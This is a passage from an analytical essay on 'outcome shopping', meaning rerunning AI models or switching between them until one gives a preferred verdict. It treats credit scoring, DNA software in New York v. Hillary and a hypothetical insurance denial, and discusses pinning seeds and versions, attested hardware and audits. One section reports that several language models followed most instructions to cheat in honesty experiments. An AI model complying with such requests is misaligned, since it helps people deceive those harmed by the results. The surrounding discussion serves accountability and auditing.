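The fourth condition, presenting the chosen output as the ordinary result, is mostly not met. The rules openly let lenders choose, so Fannie Mae has no reason to assume that the score it gets is the only one the lender saw. Lenders must also mark every VantageScore loan with a special code, according to Fannie Mae's *VantageScore® 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026). Freddie Mac will tell investors which model was used for a loan (*Purchase and Securitization of VantageScore® 4.0 Loans*, 2026), and Fannie Mae (2026) planned to add this information to its files on credit-risk investments from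 26 October. By the definition used here, the practice is open selection by outcome. It would become outcome shopping if a lender told an investor that it had looked at only one score.

But the labels show only which model the lender used, not whether the lender had also seen the other score. A loan marked "VantageScore 760" might come from a lender that never looked at Classic FICO, or from one that saw a Classic FICO score of 701 and left it out. Investors can discount VantageScore loans as a group, and they should discount Classic FICO loans too, since some of those come from lenders that rejected a lower VantageScore. But they cannot tell which individual loans deserve the discount. The bond investors that Sangiorgi and Spatt describe had the same problem, because they could not tell whether an issuer had bought other ratings and hidden them.

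An auditor with access to enough of a lender's loan files could count how often the lender had both scores and used the higher one, because Fannie Mae requires lenders to keep the credit report and all applicable credit score information in the loan file. The 2022 plan would have made such an audit unnecessary, because Fannie Mae would have received both scores with every loan.

The borrower usually gains from this choice, unlike the policyholder in the burst-pipe case. A borrower whose lender looks at only one score may pay thousands of dollars more than a neighbour with the same credit history. This is a good argument for competition between models, or for a rule that uses both scores the same way on every loan, but a weaker one for letting each lender decide which score Fannie Mae sees.

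### Two DNA programs in *New York v. Hillary*

In 2016 Oral Nicholas Hillary faced trial for the murder of Garrett Phillips, a 12-year-old boy from Potsdam, New York. Part of the dispute was about DNA from the boy's fingernails. A sample like this can contain small amounts of DNA from several people, which an analyst may be unable to separate by eye. Laboratories therefore use software that tries a very large number of possible combinations of genetic profiles, then calculates a likelihood ratio for whether the suspect's DNA is in the sample.

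Two of the best-known programs are TrueAllele and STRmix. Both search the combinations using random draws, so the same program can give a slightly different number on a second run. In Hillary's case, the difference between the programs was bigger.

Accounts of what each program found conflict. In *New York judge again precludes STRmix from Hillary trial* (2016), Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele, says that TrueAllele examined more than a hundred items and showed that Hillary was not connected to the DNA evidence. It says prosecutors later retained John Buckleton, an expert from New Zealand, who used his own program, STRmix, on the fingernail data and found an association with Hillary. A University of California, Davis thesis, *TrueAllele® and STRmix™*, says instead that STRmix excluded Hillary and TrueAllele was inconclusive.

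Cybergenetics competes with STRmix and had a strong incentive to present its rival badly. However, its account of what STRmix found is much more plausible than the thesis's. Prosecutors tried to use the STRmix result at trial and went back to the judge after he refused, which they would probably not have done if the result had cleared the defendant. The thesis may be more accurate about TrueAllele. A program can find no support for a connection without ruling one out, and a vendor might describe an inconclusive result as showing no connection. Under either account, TrueAllele had given the prosecution nothing it could use against Hillary.

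The thesis may have taken its claim about STRmix from a defence argument. Laboratory equipment records DNA as peaks, and the analyst sets a height below which the software ignores them, because very small peaks may be noise. Buckleton set this threshold at 50 units. In an exhibit the defence sent to the judge, Mark Perlin of Cybergenetics said that peaks between 30 and 50 might suggest the DNA was not Hillary's. According to Perlin, STRmix would have excluded Hillary at a threshold of 30, the level for which it had been validated.

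Perlin was not neutral, and Cybergenetics does not give Buckleton's reasons for choosing 50. But if Perlin was right, the analyst could have reversed the result without changing programs. Buckleton also applied an older method, random match probability, and told the court that this method overstated the weight of the evidence in this case. So the prosecution's expert had produced at least two figures from the same fingernails, and the defence was asking for a third.

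The judge, Felix Catena, held a Frye hearing, at which a New York court decides whether scientists in the field generally accept a method. On 26 August he barred prosecutors from using any conclusion reached with STRmix, and on 8 September he refused to reopen the question. Buckleton had told the court that he recommended the laboratory validate STRmix by first testing it on its own equipment and samples, but nobody had done this. Catena later acquitted Hillary.

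By Cybergenetics' account, the main weakness in the STRmix evidence was that the laboratory had not validated the program. It seems to have mattered less that prosecutors had turned to a second program after the first gave an unhelpful result. If the laboratory had validated STRmix, the court might have admitted the result and left the defence to explain the disagreement at trial. A validation rule can keep out a poorly tested program, but it offers little protection when someone can choose between two validated ones.

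The thesis gives some idea of how much a user could influence the result by choosing the program. It compared TrueAllele with two versions of STRmix on 36 mixtures of DNA from two to five people. The results showed no statistically significant difference overall, but some individual comparisons gave different numbers, so the programs could still disagree on a particular case, as with Yorke's reruns.

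The case clearly meets the first condition of outcome shopping, because two programs produced results on DNA evidence from the same crime. It probably meets the second, because prosecutors retained Buckleton after the TrueAllele work. The third depends on whether they would have looked for another program if TrueAllele had linked Hillary to the fingernails. They probably wouldn't have, although an inconclusive result is a legitimate reason to try a different method.

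It fails the fourth, because the prosecution could not present the STRmix result as the only one. Hillary's lawyers knew about both programs, had an expert from a rival vendor to challenge the settings, and could ask a judge to exclude the evidence before trial. If they had received only the STRmix report, they might still have questioned the validation, but they would not have known that another program had failed to implicate their client.

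## What outcome shopping does to accountability

The policyholder with the burst pipe, unlike Hillary's lawyers, knows of only one result and can dispute only the reasons in the insurer's letter. If the employee chose that output for its verdict, rebutting those reasons may achieve nothing.

Outcome shopping deprives the policyholder of accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the burst-pipe case, the actor is the insurer and the forum is a reviewer such as an ombudsman or a court.

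Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition fits private companies too. It is stricter than the everyday meaning of "accountability". Publishing information isn't enough, because that doesn't ensure that anyone in particular will examine it. Nor is it enough to explain a decision to someone who can do nothing about it. But the consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen, for example, are good at getting people redress even though they cannot punish anyone.

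Giving an account usually has three stages: a decision-maker informs a reviewing body, the body asks questions, and then it judges. Outcome shopping makes the information in the first stage incomplete, and the other two stages depend on that information. An ombudsman who receives only the "deny" output will ask about the plumber's report but won't know to ask about the four earlier "pay" outputs.

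### The argument and its objections

The argument that outcome shopping defeats accountability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reasons an institution gives for a decision should be the reasons it made the decision.
2. In outcome shopping, the chooser keeps an output because of its result.
3. The chooser then offers the rationale in that output as the reason for the decision.
4. So the explanation the institution gives is not the true one.

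Suppose the employee gets four "pay" answers and then a "deny" that cites old water stains, and tells the policyholder that the stains are the reason for the denial. In fact, the employee wanted to deny the claim and stopped after getting an answer that supported doing so, which no ombudsman would accept as a justification.

People rationalise too, but this shows only that they fall short of the standard in the first premise. A human adjuster may dislike a claimant and then look for an exclusion, and judges may decide on a hunch before they write their reasons. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) imagines a judge who issues a good opinion and is later found to have picked the winner by letting her pet octopus choose between two labelled boxes of food. The opinion would lose its authority even though its text had not changed. A mathematical proof that came to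 someone in a dream would still be valid, because its validity depends only on its steps. The burst-pipe decision is more like the judge's, since the file can support either answer and the policyholder is relying on someone to weigh it in good faith.

Reruns are also easier to check than rationalisation. American courts are reluctant to probe officials' minds, so they examine the process behind a decision instead, as Goodwin and Salem explain in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FAR from the APA*. Unlike a hunch, each run of a model can leave an output for a court to examine.

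Creel and Hellman (2022) raise a more difficult objection in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They doubt that people who apply for jobs or loans have a general right to understand the real rule behind the decision. In their view, explanations instead help keep out improper reasons such as race, show applicants what to improve, and let people correct false information. But outcome shopping undermines these purposes as well. The letter about water stains conceals any improper motive the employee had, because it gives only the model's reasons. Even if the policyholder paid a second plumber to explain the stains, the employee could keep running the updated file through the model until it produced another ground for denial.

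The employee might dispute the second premise by saying that the "deny" output was better argued, and sometimes it will be. But the employee would have to show that they would have kept looking for a better argument if the first answer had been "deny". A good argument is also weak evidence of a good decision when a language model wrote it. Readers normally infer careful reasoning from a persuasive legal opinion, just as teachers infer understanding from a good essay, but Grimmelmann and colleagues explain that language models have made this inference unreliable. Two contradictory answers can both be well argued, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found with their legal questions.

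The best-argued denial may even result from more shopping. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) warn in *Model Multiplicity* that a developer can search for a model that makes the same troubling predictions in a more respectable way, such as without using a legally protected characteristic. An employee could likewise collect three "deny" answers and keep the one that is hardest to rebut. On the burst-pipe file, this would take ten runs on average and cost about $2.20.

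The chosen answer may also be correct. If the leak really was slow, the policy didn't cover it and the policyholder has lost no money. But nobody involved knows for certain that it was slow, and a "deny" that someone selected is little evidence of it. The damage done by the false explanation depends on the kind of review. An ombudsman who decides the claim afresh from the original documents could reach the right answer without learning about the reruns. One who checks only that the insurer followed a sensible process and gave adequate reasons would be misled. Many policyholders presumably accept the letter and never ask for a review.

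The third premise seems to fail if a named official reads the output, agrees with it and signs the letter. If the official studied the file and would have denied the claim for the same reasons without the model, the letter does give the true reasons, and the model only helped draft it. But a signature alone doesn't show that this happened. It makes the official answerable for the decision, but the reasons they give can still be false.

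The official may not know about the other runs. The Yale Journal on Regulation article describes SweetREX, an AI tool that reviewed more than a thousand sections of the US housing department's regulations and recommended changes. Managers presumed its recommendations were correct, and staff had to justify any disagreement in writing. Nobody has accused the department of choosing among several outputs. But under a rule like this, anyone who did so would largely determine the decision, and the staff who approved it could truthfully say they had followed the system.

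Having an official sign a decision is more useful if the official expects to be questioned about it. *Computer Says No* (2021) reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's advice without questioning it or looking for more information. People who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information, which reduces this bias. This helps only if they have the relevant information. An official who is given only the "deny" output can't discover the four "pay" answers by studying it more carefully.

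Even when a language model is run only once, its written rationale may not describe how it reached its answer. Grimmelman and colleagues argue that models produce legal-looking reasons by a process unlike legal reasoning. If so, an insurer that runs the file once and copies the model's reasons into a letter may also be giving a false explanation. But that insurer can at least report truthfully that it ran the model once and followed the result.

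### Bad luck and selection

A policyholder is unlucky if the model is run only once on their borderline file and returns "deny". If that were as unfair as outcome shopping, there would be little reason to single out outcome shopping.

Creel and Hellman consider whether people who call a decision arbitrary might mean that it was unpredictable, followed no rule, or was unreasonable. They conclude that people usually mean the decision served the decision-maker's own aims badly, as when a lender's poor model turns away good customers. In their view, an isolated decision of this kind wrongs nobody, because lenders owe applicants no duty to pursue profit efficiently. They allow exceptions, such as when an institution has promised to use certain criteria. They worry much more about many lenders relying on the same flawed model or data, since this can shut the same people out everywhere.

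An insurer promises to pay valid claims, so denying one breaks that promise whether the cause was chance or a scheming employee. For jobs and loans, though, Creel and Hellman accept some chance variation and even recommend adding it. In an example based on theirs, ten people are well qualified for a job, and two equally accurate models each find nine of them. One misses Juan and the other misses Alice. If every employer uses the model that misses Juan, he never gets an interview. If each employer instead picks one of the two models at random, Juan and Alice both have a fair chance.

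This works only if the employer cannot draw again. A manager who doesn't want Juan has a 50% chance of drawing the model that rejects him, but with up to three draws the chance rises to 87.5%. To Juan, the rejection looks like the outcome of an ordinary lottery. Similarly, in the earlier insurance example, choosing the result that best suited the insurer from five runs nearly tripled denials of unclear claims. Single runs make mistakes in both directions, but an employee who reruns the model only after it says "pay" leaves the mistakes that favour the insurer uncorrected.

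By Creel and Hellman's definition, outcome shopping isn't arbitrary. They argue that if someone follows an algorithm in some cases and ignores it in others, the procedure to assess includes both the person and the algorithm. The insurer's full procedure is a model plus an employee who reruns the file after every "pay" decision, and it serves a savings target well. The policyholder's complaint should be that the insurer implied it was using a different procedure. That is close to breaking a promise, which Creel and Hellman count as a wrong.

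Black and colleagues are more concerned about arbitrariness. They think two American lending laws were designed to guard against arbitrary decisions, whether or not applicants could go to another lender. But the laws usually require a lender only to explain a refusal. The lender has to justify how it makes decisions only if someone claims that its method puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Black and colleagues also distinguish arbitrary choices, which someone makes without thought or without noticing that there is a choice, from random ones, which someone deliberately leaves to chance.

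Black and colleagues' main concern is that predictive multiplicity makes decisions harder to justify. A lender could once defend its model as the most accurate one available. If an equally accurate model would have approved the applicant, accuracy no longer explains the rejection. The problem seems common. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus.

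An honest lender can still tell the applicant that it chose one model for everyone before it saw the application, for reasons it had already written down. Lawyers call this consistency procedural regularity. A lender that checks what each model would do to the applicant before choosing one cannot truthfully give the same answer. Black and colleagues recommend a written "meta-rule" that sets out what a model must do besides being accurate. In their example, a loan model must be over 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and have nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups.

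A meta-rule doesn't prevent outcome shopping by itself, because several models may satisfy it. Chou and colleagues applied further checks that worked much like a meta-rule, but models that passed them could still reverse decisions about some people. Black and colleagues suggest combining the remaining models' predictions, which would stop the lender from picking a model for each applicant.

### Who answers for what

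Bovens describes "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible. At the insurer, one employee reruns the file, a manager sets the savings target, an engineer leaves the rerun button in the software, and a vendor supplies a model that gives different answers. Perhaps nobody decided that the company should shop for outcomes. A new adjuster might learn from colleagues to rerun a file after a "pay" result.

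Bovens describes four ways a reviewer can assign responsibility. The reviewer can hold the organisation responsible as a single body, hold its head responsible for everything, hold any member responsible for the whole, or judge each person by what they did. Holding any member responsible is quick but usually unfair, since it could punish an adjuster who never reran a file. Judging each person individually is fairest, but the reviewer needs to know who did what.

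Outcome shopping is probably best handled by holding the insurer responsible to outsiders and the employee responsible to the insurer. The policyholder has a contract with the company and cannot find out which employee reran the file. The company can find out, and it controls who may rerun a file, what targets they have and what goes into the letter, so it should answer for the denial even if it had forbidden reruns. The employee should answer for rerunning the file after a "pay" answer and for leaving the earlier answers out. If the employee was following a manager's instructions or chasing a target that made reruns almost inevitable, more of the blame belongs higher up.

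An employee can also deceive the insurer. An adjuster who feels sorry for a policyholder might rerun the model until "deny" becomes "pay", and the company then pays a claim it might not owe. In that case the insurer is the forum and the adjuster is the actor.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996. They are the problem of many hands, treating errors as unavoidable "bugs", blaming the computer as if it were a person, and letting software companies own a product without being liable for it. Outcome shopping gives people new ways to use these excuses. An employee can dismiss the four "pay" answers as glitches, although they differ from the "deny" answer only in their verdict. The letter can attribute the conclusion to "our AI review", which makes the model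 look like the decision-maker when a person chose which of its answers to use.

The vendor's responsibility is narrower. It sells a model whose answers vary, but it doesn't know which answer the insurer wants or which one the insurer puts in the letter. It should be responsible for what it controls, such as whether it warns customers that answers vary and tells them when a model changes. If it markets a tool as consistent and the tool isn't, it shares the blame for the resulting errors. The vendor may disclaim all of this responsibility in its terms of service, which is the kind of ownership without liability that Cooper and colleagues criticise.

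Customers often know little about the AI they buy. Goodwin and Salem argue that US federal agencies usually buy AI under rules for ordinary commercial products, which give them little power to make a vendor disclose its training data, the model's internal numbers or its audit logs. They want agencies to use a slower procedure that lets them negotiate for this information when AI informs important decisions. Lacking the information seriously hinders explaining why a model gave an answer, but it is much less of an excuse for outcome shopping, because an institution can count its own runs without knowing anything about the model's training.

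### Experiments on delegation and advice

No experiment has tested whether people become less honest when they can rerun an AI model on someone else's case. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who delegate a task to AI or choose whose advice to follow.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard test of honesty given to 597 American participants. Each participant saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so reporting the true total paid 35 cents and reporting a six every time paid 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

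| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | about 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the cheating. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were nearly the same. The 15% figure relies on a strict definition of honesty, since anyone who set the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as dishonest. But the main findings held when the researchers used the size of the reported rolls instead.

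Rerunning a model is probably more like setting the dial than writing out the rules. The employee asks the same neutral question again, without ever telling the model to deny the claim, and can tell themselves they were only double-checking. But the participants were cheating a research project out of a few cents, while an employee who denies a valid claim hurts a particular person and might be fired for it, so the percentages may not apply to employees.

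When 390 other participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear evidence that they asked machines for more of it than they asked people. But in this experiment and a similar one about declaring income for tax, four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, obeyed about 60% to 95% of the instructions to cheat fully, while people obeyed about 25% to 40%, although refusing cost them money.

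Those models are now old, and strongly worded prohibitions made them cheat less. But even a model that refused every dishonest request would not protect against outcome shopping, because the employee doesn't make one. A human colleague would notice being asked about the same file five times and might object. The model normally processes each run as a new request, and the employee doesn't have to mention the earlier ones.

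Köbis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes a similar pattern with human agents, in an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber. Participants appointed someone to decide how much of their money to give away. They tended to appoint whoever would give the least, and donations fell. In both experiments, participants picked the agent before it acted for them, much as an insurer might choose a harsh vendor, whereas with reruns people could pick the result itself.

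Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. The 2022 paper found that artificial agents could encourage cooperation in a game where everyone risks a loss unless the group contributes enough. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) tested what happened when people could secretly let a language model make their choices in games with others. They did so about 41% of the time, but payoffs hardly changed, averaging 0.71 on the study's index compared with 0.69 when everyone knew they were dealing with a person. These participants accepted the model's choice, whereas someone who shops for outcomes only appears to delegate the decision while keeping control of it.

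People can also be selective about which advice they follow. In one experiment, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They did not follow it blindly, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, the source of the advice made no significant difference.

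Someone who gets only one prediction has to follow it or explain why they didn't. If they can rerun the model, they may get a prediction that agrees with their prejudice, and can then truthfully report that they followed the algorithm.

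## Pinning the seed and the version

A chooser gains nothing by rerunning a model if the same file always produces the same answer. An insurer can try to guarantee this by pinning, which means fixing the model version, the settings, the seed and everything else that affects the output. A reviewer who repeats the run should then get the same denial, word for word. That would show that the output came from the model the insurer named and that nobody edited it afterwards. Pinning is hard to achieve with hosted language models, and a chooser can get around it even where it works.

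### What has to stay the same

Before a model reads the burst-pipe file, the insurer's software combines the prompt, the claim documents and any other material it looks up. The verdict can change if any of this material changes, or if the model, its settings, the seed or the servers change.

| What to fix | How it could change between two runs |
|---|---|
| Prompt and case file | Someone corrects a date or moves the plumber's report |
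| Retrieved documents | The software looks up the insurer's guidance on leaks, which the insurer has since updated |
| Weights (the numbers inside the model) | The vendor puts a new model behind the same name |
| Decoding settings | The default effort level changes |
| Seed | The software uses a new random seed for each request |
| Software | An update changes how the server does its arithmetic |
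| Hardware | The vendor moves the model to another type of chip, or spreads it over more chips |

An AI agent also depends on its tools. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a system for recording what agents do, points out that each tool has its own versions and ways of failing. If an agent checks the weather on the day of the leak, repeating the run exactly requires the weather service to give the same reply.

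### Rounding and other customers' requests

In Yorke's test, rerunning GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 changed about a fifth of outcomes, even though the seed shouldn't matter and the answer shouldn't change at that temperature. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this kind of variation to rounding.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1004, rounds it to 1000, and loses the other fours the same way. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 1000 and 8, and their sum of 1008 rounds to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does billions of additions.

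On a shared service, the order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling, because it processes several customers' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the batch is small, the software may split each sum between several processing units to keep them all busy. When the batch is large, each unit has enough sums of its own and can add each one from start to finish. The burst-pipe claim can therefore get slightly different scores at midnight and at noon, even if the insurer changes nothing.

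Thinking Machines Lab argues that answers vary mainly because the set of requests a server processes together changes, not because processing units finish in an unpredictable order, as is commonly claimed. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result every time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would also repeat its answers, but the insurer cannot recreate the requests that other customers sent at the same moment.

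A tiny rounding difference changes a token only if two candidates are almost tied, or if the random draw falls almost exactly on the boundary between them. This is rare for any one token, but an answer can have thousands. If it happened once in 10,000 tokens, an answer of 5,000 tokens would have a 39% chance of at least one change, and everything after that point could be different. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially severe in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning. It also found that changing the number or version of the chips affected the answers.

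Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download. It ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Both birthplaces are correct, and many such differences wouldn't affect a verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues also found that a temperature of 0 greatly reduced disagreement between runs on a hosted model but did not eliminate it. A chooser using a pinned model on a shared service has fewer chances to change the answer, but still has some.

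### Exact repeatability and its cost

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab released software that always adds the numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. It was slower, though. A smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one component.

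LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program many organisations use to run language models. vLLM, a similar program, also has a batch-invariant mode. Zhao and colleagues found that this approach could reduce the number of tokens a server produces by up to 74%.

Other customers may also have to wait. In *LLM-42* (2026), when one request that needed a repeatable answer joined ten that didn't, the output of the whole batch fell by 56%, because every request had to use the slower arithmetic. The paper suggests this may be why operators mostly keep deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

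Newer designs avoid some of the slowdown. LLM-42 generates tokens the fast way, checks them at intervals with a repeatable calculation, and goes back if they don't match. It checks only the requests that need repeatable answers. *MarginGate* (2026) checks even less often, only when the leading candidates are so close that rounding could change the choice.

CoRun, built by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the fast arithmetic but pads each batch with dummy entries so that its size never changes. It also processes each new prompt by itself. In one test with 32 requests, one generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant software and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun would suit an insurer that processes hundreds of claims overnight, but it was slower than the batch-invariant software when only one request was running and there were more than 64 slots to fill.

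Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun's repeatability on 32 prompts for each of three models, and every answer matched. The answers were at most eight tokens long, far shorter than a reasoning model's, but the paper also gives a mathematical proof that longer answers should match if the hardware and software stay the same.

Du and Chen (2026) take a stricter approach in *Audita*, which describes a system for working out which AI agent caused an accident. They repeat runs one at a time on an otherwise idle server because, they say, simultaneous requests can prevent an exact match even in batch-invariant modes. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the 1,000 identical answers, and the difference may depend on the software. A reviewer with only one disputed file can take the same precaution.

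These costs are small for a consequential decision. A 74% drop in output means each answer takes nearly four times as much computing. If a vendor raised its price in proportion, the first run on the burst-pipe file would cost about $1.40 instead of 36 cents. The insurer may not be able to buy a repeatable run of the model it wants, which is a bigger obstacle than the price.

### What vendors offer

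OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised "(mostly) consistent outputs" and introduced a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when OpenAI alters its systems in a way that might affect the answers. OpenAI now marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning that it no longer recommends them and may remove them. Google Cloud still documents a seed, but neither company guarantees identical answers.

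Vendors are also withdrawing the settings that control randomness. Google deprecated temperature, top-P and top-K on 21 July 2026, and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* says the service ignores them for that model. An insurer that sets the temperature to 0 might wrongly believe it has turned off the randomness. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the API version dated 21 October 2026 returns an error if a customer sends any of the three settings, so the customer is unlikely to miss the change.

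Google Cloud suggests controlling determinism by adjusting how much the model reasons and fixing the format of its answer. Requiring the model to answer only "pay" or "deny" would make runs easier to compare, but it wouldn't make the model choose the same word each time.

Pinning a version is easier. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models with a date in the name, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 snapshot of 7 August 2025. A name without a date can refer to different models over time, so an insurer that recorded only such a name might later be unable to tell which model had assessed a claim. Even under a dated name, the vendor's software and hardware may change, which is why OpenAI introduced the fingerprint.

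An institution can get full control by downloading a model's weights, running the model on its own machines, and keeping a copy of the software. It then can't use models that vendors offer only as a service. Decision models as steady as Laya may avoid the problem.

### Checking which model answered

A version name in a claim file doesn't prove which model ran. The insurer could name one model and use another, or the vendor could run a cheaper model under the same name.

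If runs are exactly repeatable, a reviewer can run the file again and compare the texts, since a different model would almost never write the same thousand tokens. On an ordinary shared service, though, honest vendors would often fail this test. The most common of the 80 texts about Feynman appeared only 78 times in 1,000, so two genuine runs would match less than 8% of the time.

The reviewer can compare frequencies instead. Suppose the promised model answers "pay" in 70% of runs on a test file, and a cheaper substitute in 50%. The reviewer would need just over 60 runs, costing about $13, to tell them apart with a 5% chance of accusing an honest vendor and a 5% chance of missing the substitution. If the substitute answered "pay" 65% of the time, the reviewer would need about 950 runs, costing about $190. Testing several files or comparing whole texts would probably take fewer runs, because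 each run would reveal more about the model. Du and Chen also use statistics for hosted models, repeating the run several times and reporting a range of uncertainty and a measure of how closely the repeats follow the original.

The reviewer also has to know that the genuine model outputs "pay" 70% of the time. If only the vendor runs that model, the reviewer has to get this figure from the vendor's own service. The test could then expose an insurer that named the wrong model, but not a vendor that had given every customer the substitute from the start. It also could not show which model the vendor was running a year earlier, when the insurer decided the claim.

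Attested hardware can provide evidence from the time of the run. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a statement of which software and weights it loaded, and a reviewer checks the signature with the chip maker's public key. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, a design cited by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, uses protected hardware to issue a token for each action an agent takes. The reviewer has to trust the chip maker and needs a reliable fingerprint of the genuine model to compare with the statement.

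A proof of inference relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip maker. The vendor publishes a short code that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it includes a proof that those weights produced it. Making the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, which is a serious burden when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning.

None of these methods reveals how many times the insurer ran the file. If it made ten genuine runs on attested hardware, it would have ten valid signatures and could show the reviewer only the one for "deny".

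### When the version is gone

A pinned version can be used only as long as the vendor keeps it running. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. By December 2026 it had retired five Claude models with 2025 dates in their names, each 12 to 14 months after the date in its name. Appeals and lawsuits can easily last longer than that.

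OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less, and may give only two weeks for previews. It announced the retirement of GPT-4.1, the model in Yorke's test, on 14 October 2026 and will shut it down three months later, on 14 January 2027. When OpenAI shuts down a model, customised versions of it stop working too.

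A reviewer can lose access even earlier. In September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. A court's expert who had never used one might have to ask the insurer for access.

If the insurer saved the model's outputs, a reviewer can still replay them. NovaFabric does this by supplying the stored answers in place of the model. It made no live model calls in any of ten test scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion, because it did not also supply stored replies for the tools. A replay reproduces only one run, so it cannot show that the model would have answered "pay" in 70% of other runs.

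The insurer could run the file on the replacement model, but this would produce a new decision and reveal little about the old one. The best remedy for the policyholder may be to have a person review the original documents, since that doesn't depend on any model, but it would not show whether the insurer had shopped for the original "deny".

Vendors could keep old models available for disputes. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated access after it shuts a model down. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make past models available again. Neither gives a policyholder a right to have a file rerun.

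The insurer can prepare during the notice period by running each disputed file 20 more times and keeping every output. This would cost about $4 for a file like the burst-pipe claim. Twenty runs would give only a rough estimate of the chance of "deny," but that would usually be enough to distinguish a 30% chance from a 95% chance. A lender that owns its credit model can simply keep the old version, as Chou and colleagues recommend.

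### Choosing the seed or editing the file

Suppose the insurer solves all these problems, so that the same file, version and seed always give the same answer. An employee tries seeds 1 and 2 and gets "pay" both times, then tries seed 3, gets "deny", and records seed 3 in the file. A reviewer who repeats the run will get "deny" every time.

The odds are the same as for ordinary reruns, so ten seeds would almost always be enough. OpenAI's API accepts any 64-bit whole number as a seed, which allows about 18 billion billion of them. Pinning also makes the selected answer look more reliable than it is. Without a pinned seed, a reviewer who reran the file would get "pay" most of the time and might become suspicious.

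A reviewer who tried other seeds would find that the case was close but, as with ordinary reruns, this wouldn't prove that anyone had picked the seed for its result. An unexplained change of seed from one file to the next would be more suspicious. Programmers often use the same seed for everything. For example, 42 appears in both Microsoft's guide to reproducible output and the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The insurer could remove the choice of seed by using one seed for every file, or by drawing seeds in a way that nobody can control.

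The employee could instead edit the file. An extra space or a date in another format slightly changes the model's scores, and even rounding differences were enough to produce 80 different texts about Feynman. A file with ten places where the employee could type one space or two has 1,024 possible versions, and a file with 20 such places has more than a million. Some edits won't change the verdict, so this may take more attempts than changing the seed, but a person reading the file would see nothing wrong.

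Small edits to the input can change a model's answer even when the model has no random draws, as adding a name to a CV did with Laya. The insurer could reduce the problem with software that removes unnecessary formatting and puts the documents in a fixed order before the model reads them. This would not stop an employee from rewriting their summary of a phone call with the policyholder until the answer changed.

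Pinning can also preserve a known fault. Suppose the pinned version misreads one plumbing firm's report form and treats the date of an old repair as the date the leak began. Sudden leaks then look slow, the claims are denied, and every rerun repeats the mistake. An insurer that benefits from these denials could refuse to update the model and say it was treating all customers consistently.

A consistent system can still be inaccurate. Seyedkazemi Ardebili cites research covering thousands of runs by AI agents in finance, which found no detectable correlation between the agents' consistency and their accuracy. The insurer therefore needs a way to replace a faulty version for every affected file, whether it paid or denied the claim. If it can, it should keep the old version, but use it only to examine past decisions.

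## Audit logs and the discarded runs

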